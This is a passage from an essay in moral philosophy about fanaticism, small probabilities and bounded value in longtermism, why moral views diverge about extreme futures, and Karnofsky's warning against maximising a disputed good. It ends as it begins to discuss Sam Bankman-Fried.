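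The main argument for fanaticism is that denying it leads to worse conclusions. Suppose you think no prize with a one in a billion chance is better than saving 1,000 lives for certain. If you think some prize at those odds is better than saving one life for certain, you have to reverse your verdict when both the prize and the number of lives are multiplied by 1,000, although each life still counts the same. If you think no prize at those odds is better than the certain good, however small that good becomes, then somewhere between one in a billion and certainty there must be two probabilities, as close together as you like, such that no prize at the lower one is better than even a trivial prize at the higher one.

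Wilkinson's last objection involves the ancient Indus Valley, about which archaeologists still know little. It relies on the principle of stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Almost everyone agrees that you should prefer the dominant option.

Suppose you are choosing between saving one life for certain and a long shot at enormous value. You are also very unsure how much good or bad the Indus Valley civilisation contained, which your choice can't affect but which is part of the total value of the world. Saving one life lifts the world past a given level of value only if the total would otherwise have fallen just short of it. If your uncertainty is wide enough, the chance of this is tiny at every level, and can be smaller than the chance that the long shot succeeds and lifts the world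 past the same level. The long shot then dominates, so you ought to take it.

If you spent years studying the Indus Valley and learned exactly how much value it contained, your uncertainty would be gone. Whatever the answer was, as someone who denies fanaticism you would go back to saving a life for certain. So you would have to take the long shot today while knowing that any discovery would change your mind. You could avoid this by letting the facts about the Indus Valley affect which charity is better, but Wilkinson finds that absurd too, since your choice can't change those facts.

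This is a serious problem for moderation, but fanaticism has a very similar one. Before either game is played, a fanatic with a ticket for one St Petersburg game has no reason to prefer a ticket for another, independent game. But however the first game turns out, the fanatic will want to swap the result for the second ticket. Barrett argues more generally that the arguments against moderation either work only against some versions of it or raise problems that fanatics share. If so, inconsistency in moderate views is not a good reason to choose fanaticism, and how wrong fanaticism seems still counts against it.

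### Ignoring very small probabilities

The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714 that we should treat very small probabilities as zero. One difficulty is that we can divide any outcome into versions so specific that each has a very small probability. You might have an even chance of ten more happy years, but those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each extremely unlikely. If you treated the probability of each as zero, you would ignore the chance of ten more happy years altogether.

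Beckstead and Thomas describe an improved version called tail discounting. It sets a threshold, such as one in 100,000, and ignores the best and worst results of each option up to that probability, except to break ties. How finely we describe the results no longer matters. But wherever the threshold is set, results just below it lose nearly all their weight. Creating 10^80 lives with a probability a trillionth of a percent below the threshold would be no better than creating one life with a probability just above it. Someone who ignores chances of one in 100,000 might also still give up any certain good for a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of a large enough prize.

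Barrett finds another gap in tail discounting. Suppose the long-shot research competes with a charity that would certainly save 1,000 lives, and there is a 1% chance that the vast future will happen whatever you do.

| Your choice | Vast future happens anyway (1%) | Only your research can bring it about (1 in 10^18) | It doesn't happen (almost 99%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give to the charity | 10^27 + 1,000 lives | 1,000 lives | 1,000 lives |
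| Fund the research | 10^27 lives | 10^27 lives | 0 |

A vast future now has a probability of at least 1%, which is far too high to ignore. Under tail discounting, the extra probability of one in 10^18 therefore counts in full, and the research ranks as the better option, although it is as unlikely to achieve anything as before.

Barrett is most attracted to a view that ignores tiny chances of *making a difference*, rather than tiny chances of an outcome. On that view, the charity is the better choice with or without the 1% chance. Barrett doesn't insist on this view, and mainly wants to show that we have no good reason to give up the common-sense belief that fanaticism is wrong.

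Discounting differences is a problem because small chances can add up across people. Suppose everyone ignores chances below one in a million, and ten million donors could each raise the chance of stopping a deadly pandemic by one in ten million. Together they could ensure it was stopped, but each would ignore their own contribution and give the money to something else. Barrett's view could require them to assess what they can do as a group. But then whether a chance is too small to matter would depend on whom we count as acting together.

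### Value that levels off

A bounded view deals with the size of the prize instead. It can take the form

*V* = *f*(total wellbeing),

where *f* always rises but levels off towards a limit. For example, measure total wellbeing, *T*, in trillions of good lives, and let *V* = *T*/(*T* + 1). A world with a trillion good lives scores 0.5, one with 99 trillion scores 0.99, and no world ever scores 1. If you can have 0.5 for certain, no gamble with less than an even chance of success is better when failure leaves nothing. Fanaticism is therefore false.

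Barrett objects that bounded views imply we should turn down large prizes even when the odds are good. Suppose you are nearly certain that the world contains ten billion people, but there is a one in 10^18 chance that you are the only one. You can either add 10^60 happy lives if the ten billion exist, or add one happy life if you are alone. If the value of ten billion lives is close enough to the limit, the second option is better on a bounded view, although it offers only a tiny chance of a tiny gain. A defender can set the limit much higher, but the view is then nearly linear across a wider range of prizes and implies that we should accept longer odds.

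Another problem for bounded views is that a limit on how good things can be seems more believable than a limit on how bad they can be. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that further years of misery become less bad as they accumulate. A bounded view could limit only the good, but this would affect its evaluation of futures that contain both good and bad.

Bounded views may also differ less from linear ones in practice than they seem to. Our choices never start from an empty universe, because billions of people and far more animals have already lived, and there may be others elsewhere. On a curve that is levelling off, these lives bring us to a part where the slope is gentle. A short stretch of a smooth curve is also nearly straight. Using *V* = *T*/(*T* + 1) again, compare one trillion good lives for certain with a 10% chance of 20 trillion:

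| | Expected gain in value if nothing else exists | If 1,000 trillion good lives exist already |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion lives for certain | 0.5 | 0.00000100 |
| 10% chance of 20 trillion lives | 0.095 | 0.00000196 |

In an otherwise empty universe, the certain option is about five times as good as the gamble. In the large universe, the gamble is almost twice as good as the certain option. A linear view would make it twice as good, because its expected number of lives is twice as high.

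The result depends on the shape of the curve, though. With *V* = 1 − *e*^(−*T*), the lives that already exist reduce both gains by the same factor, so the certain option remains better however large the universe is.

In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2020) prove a related result for the average view and for variable-value views, on which extra people add less and less value. Suppose ten billion people have wellbeing 1, and we can either raise them all to 2 or create a trillion more people at 1.5. If we count only people, the first option gives an average of 2 and the second an average just under 1.5. If we also count 10^15 animals whose wellbeing averages 0, the first gives about 0.00002 and the second about 0.0015, so the average view now favours creating the new people.

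In general, adding a group to a very large background population changes the overall average by roughly

(the group's total wellbeing − its size × the background average) ÷ the size of the background.

The average view therefore comes to rank our options in the same way as a critical-level view whose critical level is the background average. As on the total view, value is linear in the number of people, but a bigger future is better only if future people will be better off than the background average. Tarsney and Thomas argue that the real background is large enough to make avoiding extinction much more important on the average view. They argue more tentatively that the same is true on variable-value views.

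Uncertainty about the background can require someone who uses a bounded function of total wellbeing to take the long shot, even when the background's size alone would not. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, shows that if we are unsure enough about the rest of the universe, and very extreme totals remain likely enough, the option with the higher expected total dominates. Anyone who prefers more wellbeing to less then has to choose it, whatever the shape of their function. This is why the long shot dominates in the Indus Valley case.

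Tarsney's rough rule is that a chance *p* of an astronomically good result dominates saving *s* lives for certain when *p* is greater than about *s* divided by the spread of our uncertainty, meaning the width of the middle half of the possibilities. He thinks our ignorance about past humans and animals alone gives a spread of at least billions of lives. With a spread of one billion, you would have to give up saving one life for certain if the chance of the astronomical result were greater than about one in a billion. You could still turn down Dyson's Wager, where the chance is one in 10^18.

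### How much longtermism depends on fanaticism

Strong longtermism requires much less than fanaticism, which covers every probability above zero. Longtermists only need to cover the probabilities that real projects offer. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, spending $1 billion on AI work would lower the risk of catastrophe by one in 100,000. Few people would call a society fanatical for spending money at those odds when everyone's life is at stake. People wear seat belts on short journeys, where the chance of a fatal crash is much lower.

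The other answer is that the argument often does depend on chances most people would ignore. If the benefits are proportional to the amount spent, a donor who gives $3,500 to the same work lowers the risk by about 3.5 in 100 billion. The population that would make the gift worthwhile may also be unlikely. On Tarsney's cautious figures for pandemic research, the probability that the gift makes the difference and that this population comes to exist could be 10^−18 or less. Someone who accepts the government's reasons but refuses the donor's gamble would apply the case for strong longtermism to public spending but not to private giving.

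A general dislike of long shots is also not enough to justify refusing the donor's gamble. Tail discounting won't justify refusal for anyone who already gives humanity a reasonable chance of a long future, because a slight increase in that chance then counts in full. Discounting small differences in probability would justify it, but it would also mean ignoring small contributions that add up.

A bounded view may not justify it either. Tarsney compares saving one life for about $3,500 with spending that money on reducing existential risk, and assumes only a 1% chance that survival leads to an astronomically good future. He estimates that the money has between a 1.4 in 10^15 and a 3.5 in 10^12 chance, roughly, of bringing about such a future. The probability needed for dominance falls within that range, and he thinks a careful analysis would probably favour reducing the risk. These figures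 come from multiplying guesses together, so a reader who is a thousand times more pessimistic could reasonably disagree.

Tarsney takes a middle position, on which reason permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most thoroughgoing fanaticism and its opposite. He points out that there is always a small chance that you are carrying a new disease that could wipe out humanity. If survival is valuable enough, maximising expected value could require you to give up restaurants and wear protective equipment to work every day, but Tarsney's view permits you to keep eating out.

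## Why moral views that agree today disagree about extreme options

To weigh a tiny chance of an enormously good future, you need some idea of what would make it good. People with different moral views disagree widely about that, although they agree about most of the choices they face. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018), links this to the statistical fact that when two measures are correlated, the top scorer on one is rarely the top scorer on the other.

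### The best on one measure is rarely the best on another

Lewis (2015), in *Why the tails come apart*, gives examples from sport. The average NBA basketball player is about 6'7", but many thousands of taller American men don't play in the league. The tennis players with the fastest serves on record were not the best players of their time. Too much height or power might do harm, perhaps by making a player less agile. Lewis thinks such trade-offs are common, but shows that the pattern also appears without them.

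Suppose wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, that neither affects the other, and that we measure both in standard deviations above the average. About one person in 740 scores above 3, and about one in 30,000 scores above 4. If ten people score 4 on intelligence, most will be close to average in conscientiousness, giving them a total of about 4. There might be 500 people who score 3 on intelligence, of whom a few will probably score 2 on conscientiousness, for a total of 5. So the richest person will be very clever, but probably not the cleverest. A commenter on the original version of *Why the tails come apart* ran simulations in which the same item came top on both measures more than half the time only when the correlation was above about 0.95.

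Often this hardly matters. If two normally distributed measures have a correlation of 0.9, an option's expected score on the second is 0.9 times its score on the first. Among a million options, the highest score on either measure will be about 4.9. The top option on the first measure should therefore score about 4.4 on the second, which is 90% of the maximum.

They would have much more to complain about if value rose faster than the score. Suppose the value of an option is *e*^(*k* × score), so that each extra standard deviation multiplies its value by the same amount. If the top score is *m*, the option that is best on the first measure typically keeps this fraction of the value available on the second:

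*e*^(*k* × 0.9*m*) ÷ *e*^(*k* × *m*) = *e*^(−*k*(1 − 0.9)*m*).

With a million options and *k* = 5, that is *e*^(−2.45), or about 9%, so most of the value is lost even though the correlation is still 0.9.

| Number of options | Top score, *m* | Kept if value equals the score | Kept if *k* = 1 | Kept if *k* = 5 | Kept if *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 90% | 73% | 20% | 4% |
| 1 million | 4.9 | 90% | 61% | 9% | 0.7% |
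| 1 billion | 6.1 | 90% | 54% | 5% | 0.2% |

The loss grows with the number of options, because a longer list has more extreme items at the top. It depends even more on *k*. When *k* is 5, each standard deviation multiplies value by about 150, so the best of a million options is worth tens of billions of times as much as a middling one. When *k* is 1, the best is worth about 130 times as much, and someone who cares about the second measure still gets most of what they want. Disagreement about the good therefore loses more value when the best options exceed the ordinary ones by more.

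It also depends on the normal distribution, which doesn't describe everything. Another commenter on Lewis's post pointed out that different parts of the stock market can move fairly independently in ordinary times and then crash together. Staudt (2010), in *Tail Risk, Systemic Risk and Copulas*, describes tools that actuaries use to model how risks behave together in extreme cases, since ordinary cases can be a poor guide. Moral views may resemble markets at the bad end of the scale, because nearly all of them would condemn a future in which everyone is in agony. They seem to disagree at the good end.

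### From everyday choices to designed minds

Alexander starts with the word "happy". We learn it from easy cases, such as a millionaire with a loving family and a prisoner in constant pain, which don't settle exactly what it means. Scandinavian countries come out happiest when researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when they ask how much positive emotion people feel, and African countries when they ask how meaningful life is. Two people with slightly different ideas of happiness could agree on 99.9% of questions about who is happier and not notice the difference until someone asked them to compare Finland with Costa Rica.

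Alexander thinks we learn morality in much the same way. On every moral view that people take seriously, stealing from the poor is wrong and giving to charity is good, partly because we would not take a view seriously otherwise. Taken to extremes, though, utilitarianism implies that we should fill the universe with rats on heroin, and religious morality implies that we should sing hymns forever in giant cubes of semiprecious stone. These examples are jokes, but they fairly illustrate how little our agreement on ordinary cases commits us to in extreme ones.

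Alexander doubts that the statistics capture this properly. The person with the strongest grip still has strong arms, but a religious believer would consider a universe of euphoric nerve tissue an abomination, not the second-best outcome. Alexander prefers to compare moral views to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland it doesn't matter which line you take, but after that one train goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Alexander himself morally approves only of the stops that every line shares, so both destinations repel him.

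*Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"* objects that anyone can draw a diagram to suit their argument. Running a start-up or fighting in a war can be deeply meaningful and mostly miserable, which suggests that meaning and pleasure diverge from the beginning, but other examples suggest the opposite. Nobody has surveyed all the possible ways to live, so we can't calculate a correlation across them. This is a good reason not to treat 0.9, or any other figure, as a measurement of how far moral views agree. But the train-line analogy needs only some reason why moral views would agree about ordinary choices and not about extraordinary ones, which doesn't require a figure.

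Moorhouse and MacAskill offer an explanation in the case of wellbeing. Hedonists, preference-satisfaction theorists and objective-list theorists give similar advice today because what we can give people is mostly useful things, such as money, education and health, which help them to enjoy their lives, get what they want and make friends. People who could design minds from scratch could provide any one of these goods without the others.

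| Option | Hedonism | Preference satisfaction | Objective list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curing a painful disease today | Good | Good | Good |
| Minds in constant bliss, with no friends, knowledge or projects | Perhaps the best possible | Depends on what they want | Almost worthless |
| Minds with simple wants, always satisfied, and almost no feelings | Almost worthless | Perhaps the best possible | Almost worthless |
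| Long lives full of friendship, discovery and art | Good, but a waste of resources | Good, but perhaps a waste of resources | Perhaps the best possible |

If an objective-list theory is correct, filling a galaxy with blissful minds would give up nearly everything that matters, even if the people who did it were as well-meaning as those who cured the disease.

Other disagreements become practical in the same way. If people own digital minds as they own software today, they may treat them far worse than they should, or wrong them simply by owning them. If digital minds get the vote, they might soon outnumber humans and run society, which would be a disaster if human values are especially important. Someone who thinks diversity matters would be appalled by a trillion copies of one excellent life. An environmentalist might want most of the reachable universe left as a nature reserve, while someone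 who prefers flourishing lives to barren rock would think that a terrible waste. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that there is often no safe option that is great according to most reasonable moral views.

### Fussy and easygoing views

Most people would be delighted with a future far short of the best possible one. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War is over, nature has recovered and animals hardly suffer.

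They compare futures with a best feasible future, which is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. They call a future near-best, or a eutopia, if it has at least 90% of that value, and mostly great if it has at least half. A moral view is easygoing if a wide range of likely futures are mostly great by its standards, and fussy if very few are. As a rough threshold, they suggest that a view is fussy if the chance of a mostly great future by its standards is below 1%, assuming that humanity survives and that people try no harder than they do today to bring about the very best outcomes.

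Current moral views give some support to the idea that one flaw can make a society much worse than it could be. Opponents of abortion see over 70 million wrongful killings a year. People who care equally about everyone see millions of children dying of preventable diseases, and many environmentalists see the destruction of the natural world. They can't all be right, but each group thinks society has lost much of its potential value through a mistake that many people don't recognise. Slave societies made such mistakes too, and Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that the wrong often wasn't obvious even to the victims.

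They model this by treating value as a product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. Suppose there are five factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1 and unaffected by the others. A future that scores 1 on four factors and 0.05 on the fifth has an average score of 0.81, but its value is only

1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.05 = 0.05.

The mean value of a future in this model is (½)^5, or about 0.03. The benchmark for an exceptionally good future is the 99.9th percentile, which is worth about 0.48, so the mean is around 6% of the benchmark. Only about one future in 65 reaches half the benchmark. If we averaged the five factors instead of multiplying them, the mean would be 0.5 and the 99.9th percentile about 0.87, so the mean would be nearly 60% of the benchmark.

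Multiplying the factors makes sense if each good is worth little without the others. For instance, happiness may not be worth much to someone whose wants and beliefs were all chosen for them. Multiplying makes less sense if more of one good can make up for a shortage of another. The result also depends on the factors being independent, but a society wise enough to get one question right may well get others right. If all five factors always took the same value, about one future in eight would reach half the benchmark, rather than one in 65. Nobody has estimated how many factors there are or how they are related, so the model can illustrate how a future could fall far short but can't be used to estimate how likely that is.

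### Why a limit on value may not help

On a linear view, achievable value grows in proportion to the resources used well. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal civilisation that filled the Milky Way and left the rest unused would achieve one 20-billionth of the value available. Common-sense utopia, if it stayed in our solar system, would achieve a far smaller fraction.

On linear views, how well a future uses its resources also matters. Each parcel of matter and energy adds to the total value independently of the others, so some arrangement must yield the most value per parcel, and the best future repeats it as often as possible. If most other arrangements yield less than half as much, a future can fill every galaxy with happy, free people and still not be mostly great. The hedonist's best arrangement may also be worthless to an objective-list theorist, so two people with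 linear views can agree that every galaxy should be used but disagree entirely about what to put there.

A bounded view is easygoing only if it limits the value of the difference that humanity makes, and sets that limit low enough for a good future to come close to it. If the limit applies to the whole universe instead, so much value probably exists elsewhere that the view treats our contribution as nearly linear. The implications of such a view also depend on how it combines goods and bads. It could limit each separately and then subtract, or subtract first and limit the result.

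Let *f*(*x*) = *x*/(*x* + 1), where *x* is the amount of goods or bads, measured in units the size of common-sense utopia around one star. One such utopia scores 0.5, and the upper limit is 1. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) estimates that roughly 10^22 star systems are within reach.

| Future | Limits applied separately: *f*(goods) − *f*(bads) | Limit applied jointly: *f*(goods − bads) |
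|---|---|---|
| Common-sense utopia around one star | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10^22 stars of goods, no bads | almost 1 | almost 1 |
| 10^22 stars of goods, 2 stars of bads | 0.33 | almost 1 |
| A million galaxies of goods, a million of bads | 0 | 0 |
| The same, plus common-sense utopia around one star | almost 0 | 0.5 |

When the value of goods and the disvalue of bads have separate limits, a civilisation that fills the reachable universe with flourishing lives is no longer mostly great if misery takes up just two stars. The value of the goods is already so close to its limit that adding more can't compensate. Getting enough goods is easy on this view, but the view is fussy in another way, because the future has to be almost entirely free of bads.

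It becomes fussier still if badness has no limit, and Forethought gives a case that makes a limit hard to accept. Suppose the solar system is about to become a hell full of beings in excruciating pain. A machine would bring everything to a painless end with probability *p*, and would otherwise make the hell ten times as large. If a hell ten times as large is ten times as bad, you should use the machine only if *p* is above 90%. But if the first hell is already close to the limit of badness, even a small chance of a painless end could justify the risk, because the larger hell would be only slightly worse.

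The joint version is easygoing, since a future can contain a good deal of misery and still come close to the maximum. But in the last two rows of the table, two million galaxies, half of them wonderful and half terrible, are worth no more than extinction, and adding one happy solar system makes the whole future mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill think so small a change could not make so large a difference. They also object that views of this kind can violate stochastic dominance, because they depend only on the difference humanity makes.

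If goodness has a low limit and badness has none, the view may favour extinction too. Forethought calculates that the worst feasible future would then be over 10^22 times as bad as the best is good, so even a one in 10^22 chance of that worst future would give humanity's survival negative expected value.

From this, Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that easygoing views are a narrow and not very plausible group. Their case is strong against anyone who hoped that a limit on value would settle the matter. But it relies on rejecting views for their strange implications, and linear views have strange implications too, because they lead to fanaticism. They admit that a linear view prefers a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, to a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Someone who finds that harder to believe than the case of the two million galaxies can reasonably keep an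 easygoing view. The analysis also covers only views that can rank every pair of gambles, so it doesn't apply to someone who thinks some futures can't be compared.

### How far the best experiences exceed the rest

A linear view is called fussy about quality if it holds that the best uses of resources are more than twice as good as nearly all the likely alternatives. Fussy views can differ in how much value a society loses by choosing a typical use instead of the best one. The society loses two-thirds of the value if the best use is three times as good as the typical one, and 99.9% if it is a thousand times as good.

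Moorhouse and MacAskill find it very plausible that a small fraction of uses are far better than the rest. Forethought, the research organisation that published their essay, is more cautious in the later paper. It considers the claim that positive uses of resources that aren't near-best would be worth, on average, less than a thousandth as much as those that are. This doesn't follow from the fact that nearly all *possible* arrangements of matter are worthless. Nearly all possible arrangements also aren't cars, yet companies still make cars. The relevant comparison is between the best uses and those that future people are likely to choose.

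If hedonism is true, human experience offers some evidence of how much better than ordinary life the best experiences can be. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Dostoevsky said that one could give ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss his epilepsy brought. Taken literally, Dostoevsky's claim makes a second of that bliss tens of millions of times as good as a second of ordinary life. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that either man would have made the trade.

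Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, looked for the same pattern in a survey. They recruited people online, removed 13 responses that seemed to come from bots or people who weren't trying, and kept 97. Respondents recalled their two most intense pleasures and said how many times more intense the first was than the second. They then did the same for pain. The median answer was two for both. When Gómez-Emilsson and Percy simulated people drawing experiences from different distributions, a heavy-tailed lognormal distribution matched the answers better than a normal one.

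From this they argue that human feelings probably span a range of at least a hundred to one, since six or seven doublings would be enough to get from the mildest experience to the strongest. But the gap between first and second place tends to be larger than the gaps further down, as with wealth, so there is no reason to expect each step to be another doubling. The answers may also be exaggerated. Respondents had already rated each experience from 0 to 10, and more than 85% of them gave a larger ratio than their own ratings implied. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest that people squeeze their most extreme experiences together at the top of the scale. That could well be true, but people may also exaggerate when asked for a multiple. They recommend a larger survey to test for this.

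*A Replicable and Generalizable Neuroimaging‐Based Indicator of Pain Sensitivity Across Individuals* (2025) describes the Labeled Magnitude Scale, on which a barely detectable pain scores 0.014, a weak one 0.061 and the most intense sensation imaginable 1. The strongest sensation is therefore about 70 times as intense as the faintest pain and 16 times as intense as a weak one. The creator of an index of insect stings thought the range was wider, judging one bullet ant sting equal to a hundred honey bee stings. None of these ratios is close to a thousand, and all of them concern pain, which may have a wider range than pleasure.

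Other evidence suggests that feelings level off. Under Weber's law, the smallest difference we can notice between two stimuli is proportional to their size, so it is easier to tell 100 grams from 110 than 1,000 from 1,010. In the nineteenth century Gustav Fechner inferred that sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus. If pleasure worked like this, each tenfold increase in its causes would add the same amount of pleasure. Berkovich and Meiran (2023), in *Pleasant Emotional Feelings Follow One of the Most Basic Psychophysical Laws*, asked people whether pictures made them feel pleasant or unpleasant, and found that feelings became less precise as they became more pleasant, as Weber's law predicts. In a follow-up, *Both Pleasant and Unpleasant Emotional Feelings Follow Weber’s Law* (2024), the law also held for unpleasant feelings when people were asked about them directly.

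These results are weaker evidence about the best experiences than they seem. According to PsyPost's *Intriguing new study reveals positive emotions follow a classical psychophysical law*, the 2023 study had very few participants, almost all of them young women, and pictures can produce only a limited range of emotion. The law can also be interpreted differently. According to *Weber's Law as the emergent phenomenon of choices based on global inhibition* (2025), Wilhelm Wundt thought it described how we compare sensations, not how strong they are. On this view, pleasure could keep growing while we became worse at noticing small increases. Forethought adds that feelings might level off within one kind of experience but differ enormously between kinds. Holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, but holding one baby may still be many orders of magnitude better than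 eating ice cream.

Suppose you could have either ten years as good as the best moments of your life, or three days of the best experience any mind could have, followed by years that are neither good nor bad. Most people would probably choose the ten years, or at least hesitate. Since three days is a little under a thousandth of ten years, this suggests that they don't think the best possible experience is a thousand times better than the best they have known.

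People might be unable to imagine joy as intense as the worst pain. Evolution shaped our feelings in ways that helped us survive and reproduce, which didn't require the best feelings to be as good as possible. An animal can lose everything in a minute but can hardly ever gain as much that quickly, which may be why terrible pain is so much easier to produce than great joy. Minds with a different history might feel joy that matches our worst pain. On other theories of wellbeing, evidence is even harder to find. For example, nobody knows how to tell whether the deepest possible appreciation of beauty would be a thousand times better than an ordinary person's enjoyment of a sunset.

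Forethought recommends agnosticism about the claim, which seems right. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that uncertainty is a reason to expect a large gap, because even a modest chance that the best uses are vastly better greatly raises their expected value. But the same reasoning applies to a gap of any size. Forethought points out that if you give some weight to a gap of a thousand, you should also give some to gaps of a hundred thousand and ten billion, and it would be odd for your confidence to fall as fast as the numbers rise. The expected gap is then infinite, like the expected winnings in the St Petersburg game. Because this argument would make the best uses infinitely better in expectation whatever the evidence, it isn't a good reason to believe in any particular gap.

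### Whether a small fraction is a loss

Fin Moorhouse acknowledges in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that it would be odd to mourn a future full of happy people because it could have been larger or stranger, even if it falls far short of the best possible future. The joy, freedom and discovery in a future worth one part in 100,000 of the best would still be real, and could far exceed all the good in history so far, although the fraction makes that future sound barren. Our own world with all the pain removed might be worth an even smaller fraction.

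The fraction can also change when no one's life does. On a linear view, if astronomers found that the reachable universe was twice as large as they had thought, common-sense utopia would be worth half as large a share of the best feasible future, but its inhabitants would be exactly as well off as before. So a future with a low percentage can still be good, and the people in it may have nothing to regret. The percentage measures how much more someone could have achieved, which matters if anyone could achieve it.

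A reader in the same discussion suggests that if the best possible future is so narrow a target that we will probably miss it, we might do better to keep improving the world we have and settle for a very good one. This is sensible advice as long as people agree on what counts as an improvement. Nearly every moral view counts ending malaria as one, but they disagree about replacing humanity with more efficient minds. A society that kept making what it saw as improvements would eventually have to decide about changes of that kind.

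Scoring a future as a percentage of the best possible one also makes the disagreement look milder than it is, because it suggests that the future is at least somewhat good on every view. On the strictest suffering-focused views, a future that contains any torment is not good at all, and for someone who thinks the universe should stay wild, every settled star makes things worse. Both kinds of view imply that enlarging such a future only does more damage, even if others would call it nearly perfect.

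## The case against maximising a disputed good

Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy lives could say they are maximising the good, but so could someone who wants to keep it empty because they think no happiness can make up for torment. Holden Karnofsky thinks this should worry anyone who sets out to do the most good possible. He co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later ran Open Philanthropy, which has given away billions of dollars in grants. In September 2022 he published an essay for effective altruists, who try to use evidence and careful reasoning to help others as much as they can. Its title includes the warning "maximization is perilous".

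### Karnofsky's argument

The argument has three premises:

1. Maximising any one thing, X, means giving up whatever is not X each time this produces a little more X.
2. That is a terrible idea unless you are very sure that X is the right thing to maximise.
3. Nobody can reliably define or measure the good, and people committed to doing the most good disagree deeply about what it is.

People who really tried to maximise the good should expect to do serious damage. Karnofsky thought effective altruists had mostly avoided this, but he credited their good sense rather than their ideas.

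Toby Ord illustrated the first premise in a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives careers advice. Someone who takes up running gets faster, fitter and happier for a while. If they then care about nothing except their times, they may end up sacrificing their career and their relationships for the last few seconds. Ord thinks this happens with most goals. Imagine listing every project that would make people happier and working down from the best. The projects near the end add little happiness, and some of them badly damage other things. Here is a made-up example with five projects:

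| Projects carried out | Total value if only happiness counts | Total value if freedom counts too |
|---|---|---|
| The first | 50 | 20 |
| The first two | 75 | 30 |
| The first three | 90 | 30 |
| The first four | 98 | 10 |
| All five | 100 | −50 |

Stopping after three of the five projects achieves 90% of the possible happiness, and no other stopping point scores higher if freedom counts too. The last two projects add 10 points if only happiness counts, but subtract 80 if freedom is included.

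Moderation loses little here because returns diminish, but they don't diminish on every view. On some of the fussy views that Moorhouse and MacAskill describe, the best use of resources could be a thousand times better than the typical one, and stopping short of it could lose nearly all the value. The people with the most to gain from maximising are therefore also the ones whose maximising would be most worrying to those who disagree with them.

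Karnofsky's doubts about defining the good don't rest only on moral disagreement. In an interview that Wiblin and Harris published as *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (2023), he argued that adding up everyone's wellbeing impartially doesn't work mathematically. If the universe might be infinite, a dollar given to charity might help and harm infinitely many people. Helping one person for every thousand harmed would then involve the same two infinities as helping a thousand for every one harmed, so the theory gives no way to tell a good donation from a bad one. The least bad fix he knows of weights each person according to the length of the computer program needed to pick them out, so how much someone counts would depend partly on the programming language.

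The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, replied that nobody can fully justify expecting the future to resemble the past either, yet we sensibly do it. Karnofsky answered that nobody has a better idea than expecting this, but the obvious alternative to a simple system of ethics is to try to be a good person without one.

### Two camps that undo each other's work

Karnofsky's example of deep disagreement concerns the long-term future. One camp thinks the best thing anyone can do is help as many people as possible come into existence. Another worries mainly about suffering and would prefer that fewer people exist.

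Suppose each camp has $100 million. For every $1 million a camp spends on its own aim, it gains 1 point and the other camp loses 1 point. Either camp could instead spend the money on something both want, such as lowering the risk that whoever lives in the future is mistreated. Each camp would then gain 0.6 points per $1 million.

| What the camps fund | Points for the camp that wants more people | Points for the camp that wants fewer |
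|---|---|---|
| Each funds its own aim | 0 | 0 |
| The first funds its own aim, the second the shared project | 160 | −40 |
| The first funds the shared project, the second its own aim | −40 | 160 |
| Both fund the shared project | 120 | 120 |

If each camp funds its own aim, they spend $200 million and achieve nothing. Both would do much better with the shared project. But each camp scores 40 points more by funding its own aim, whatever the other does. Two camps of strict maximisers will therefore cancel each other out unless each can trust the other to keep an agreement.

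### Honesty and promises

Karnofsky also doubted that people who maximise the good can be trusted. He thought people could argue for years about whether utilitarianism allows someone to exaggerate a charity's results to attract donations, or to break a promise once they find a better use for their time.

Suppose a fundraiser could bring in an extra $4 million by inflating some figures, enough to save 1,000 people at $4,000 a life. An honest person would refuse without calculating the consequences. But if the chance of exposure is 1%, lying maximises the expected number of lives saved unless exposure would lead to more than 100,000 deaths. It might, since a scandal can put people off giving for years, but nobody knows how to estimate this, and a fundraiser who wants the money will be tempted to choose a low estimate.

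In the interview, Karnofsky said that most of the committed utilitarians he knows are extremely honest. They say honesty maximises utility, but he asks how they worked that out, when many of the world's most successful and powerful people are much less honest. He suspects that these utilitarians hold commitments their theory doesn't explain, and he illustrates this with a thought experiment. An asteroid is about to destroy Cleveland, and you could stop it for 35 cents. Nobody will blame you if you don't, and the long-run future will be the same either way. He asks whether you would spend the 35 cents on stopping the asteroid or give it to a group working to prevent extinction.

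On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, if we expect 10^24 future lives, spending 35 cents on AI safety does as much good as saving 3.5 billion lives. It would therefore do more good than saving everyone in Cleveland, which has fewer than 400,000 people. If we expect only 10^18 future lives, the 35 cents does as much good as saving 3,500 lives, and saving Cleveland is far better. Karnofsky thinks that most people who call themselves strict utilitarians would save the city, and Wiblin thought nobody would refuse to. If they are right, very few people maximise expected value in every case, even among those who believe they should.

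### Double or nothing

Two months after Karnofsky's essay, his warning seemed to come true. Sam Bankman-Fried had made billions from cryptocurrency and planned to give most of it away. In 2022, 80,000 Hours introduced him to its listeners as the biggest single source of funding committed to effective altruist and longtermist projects.

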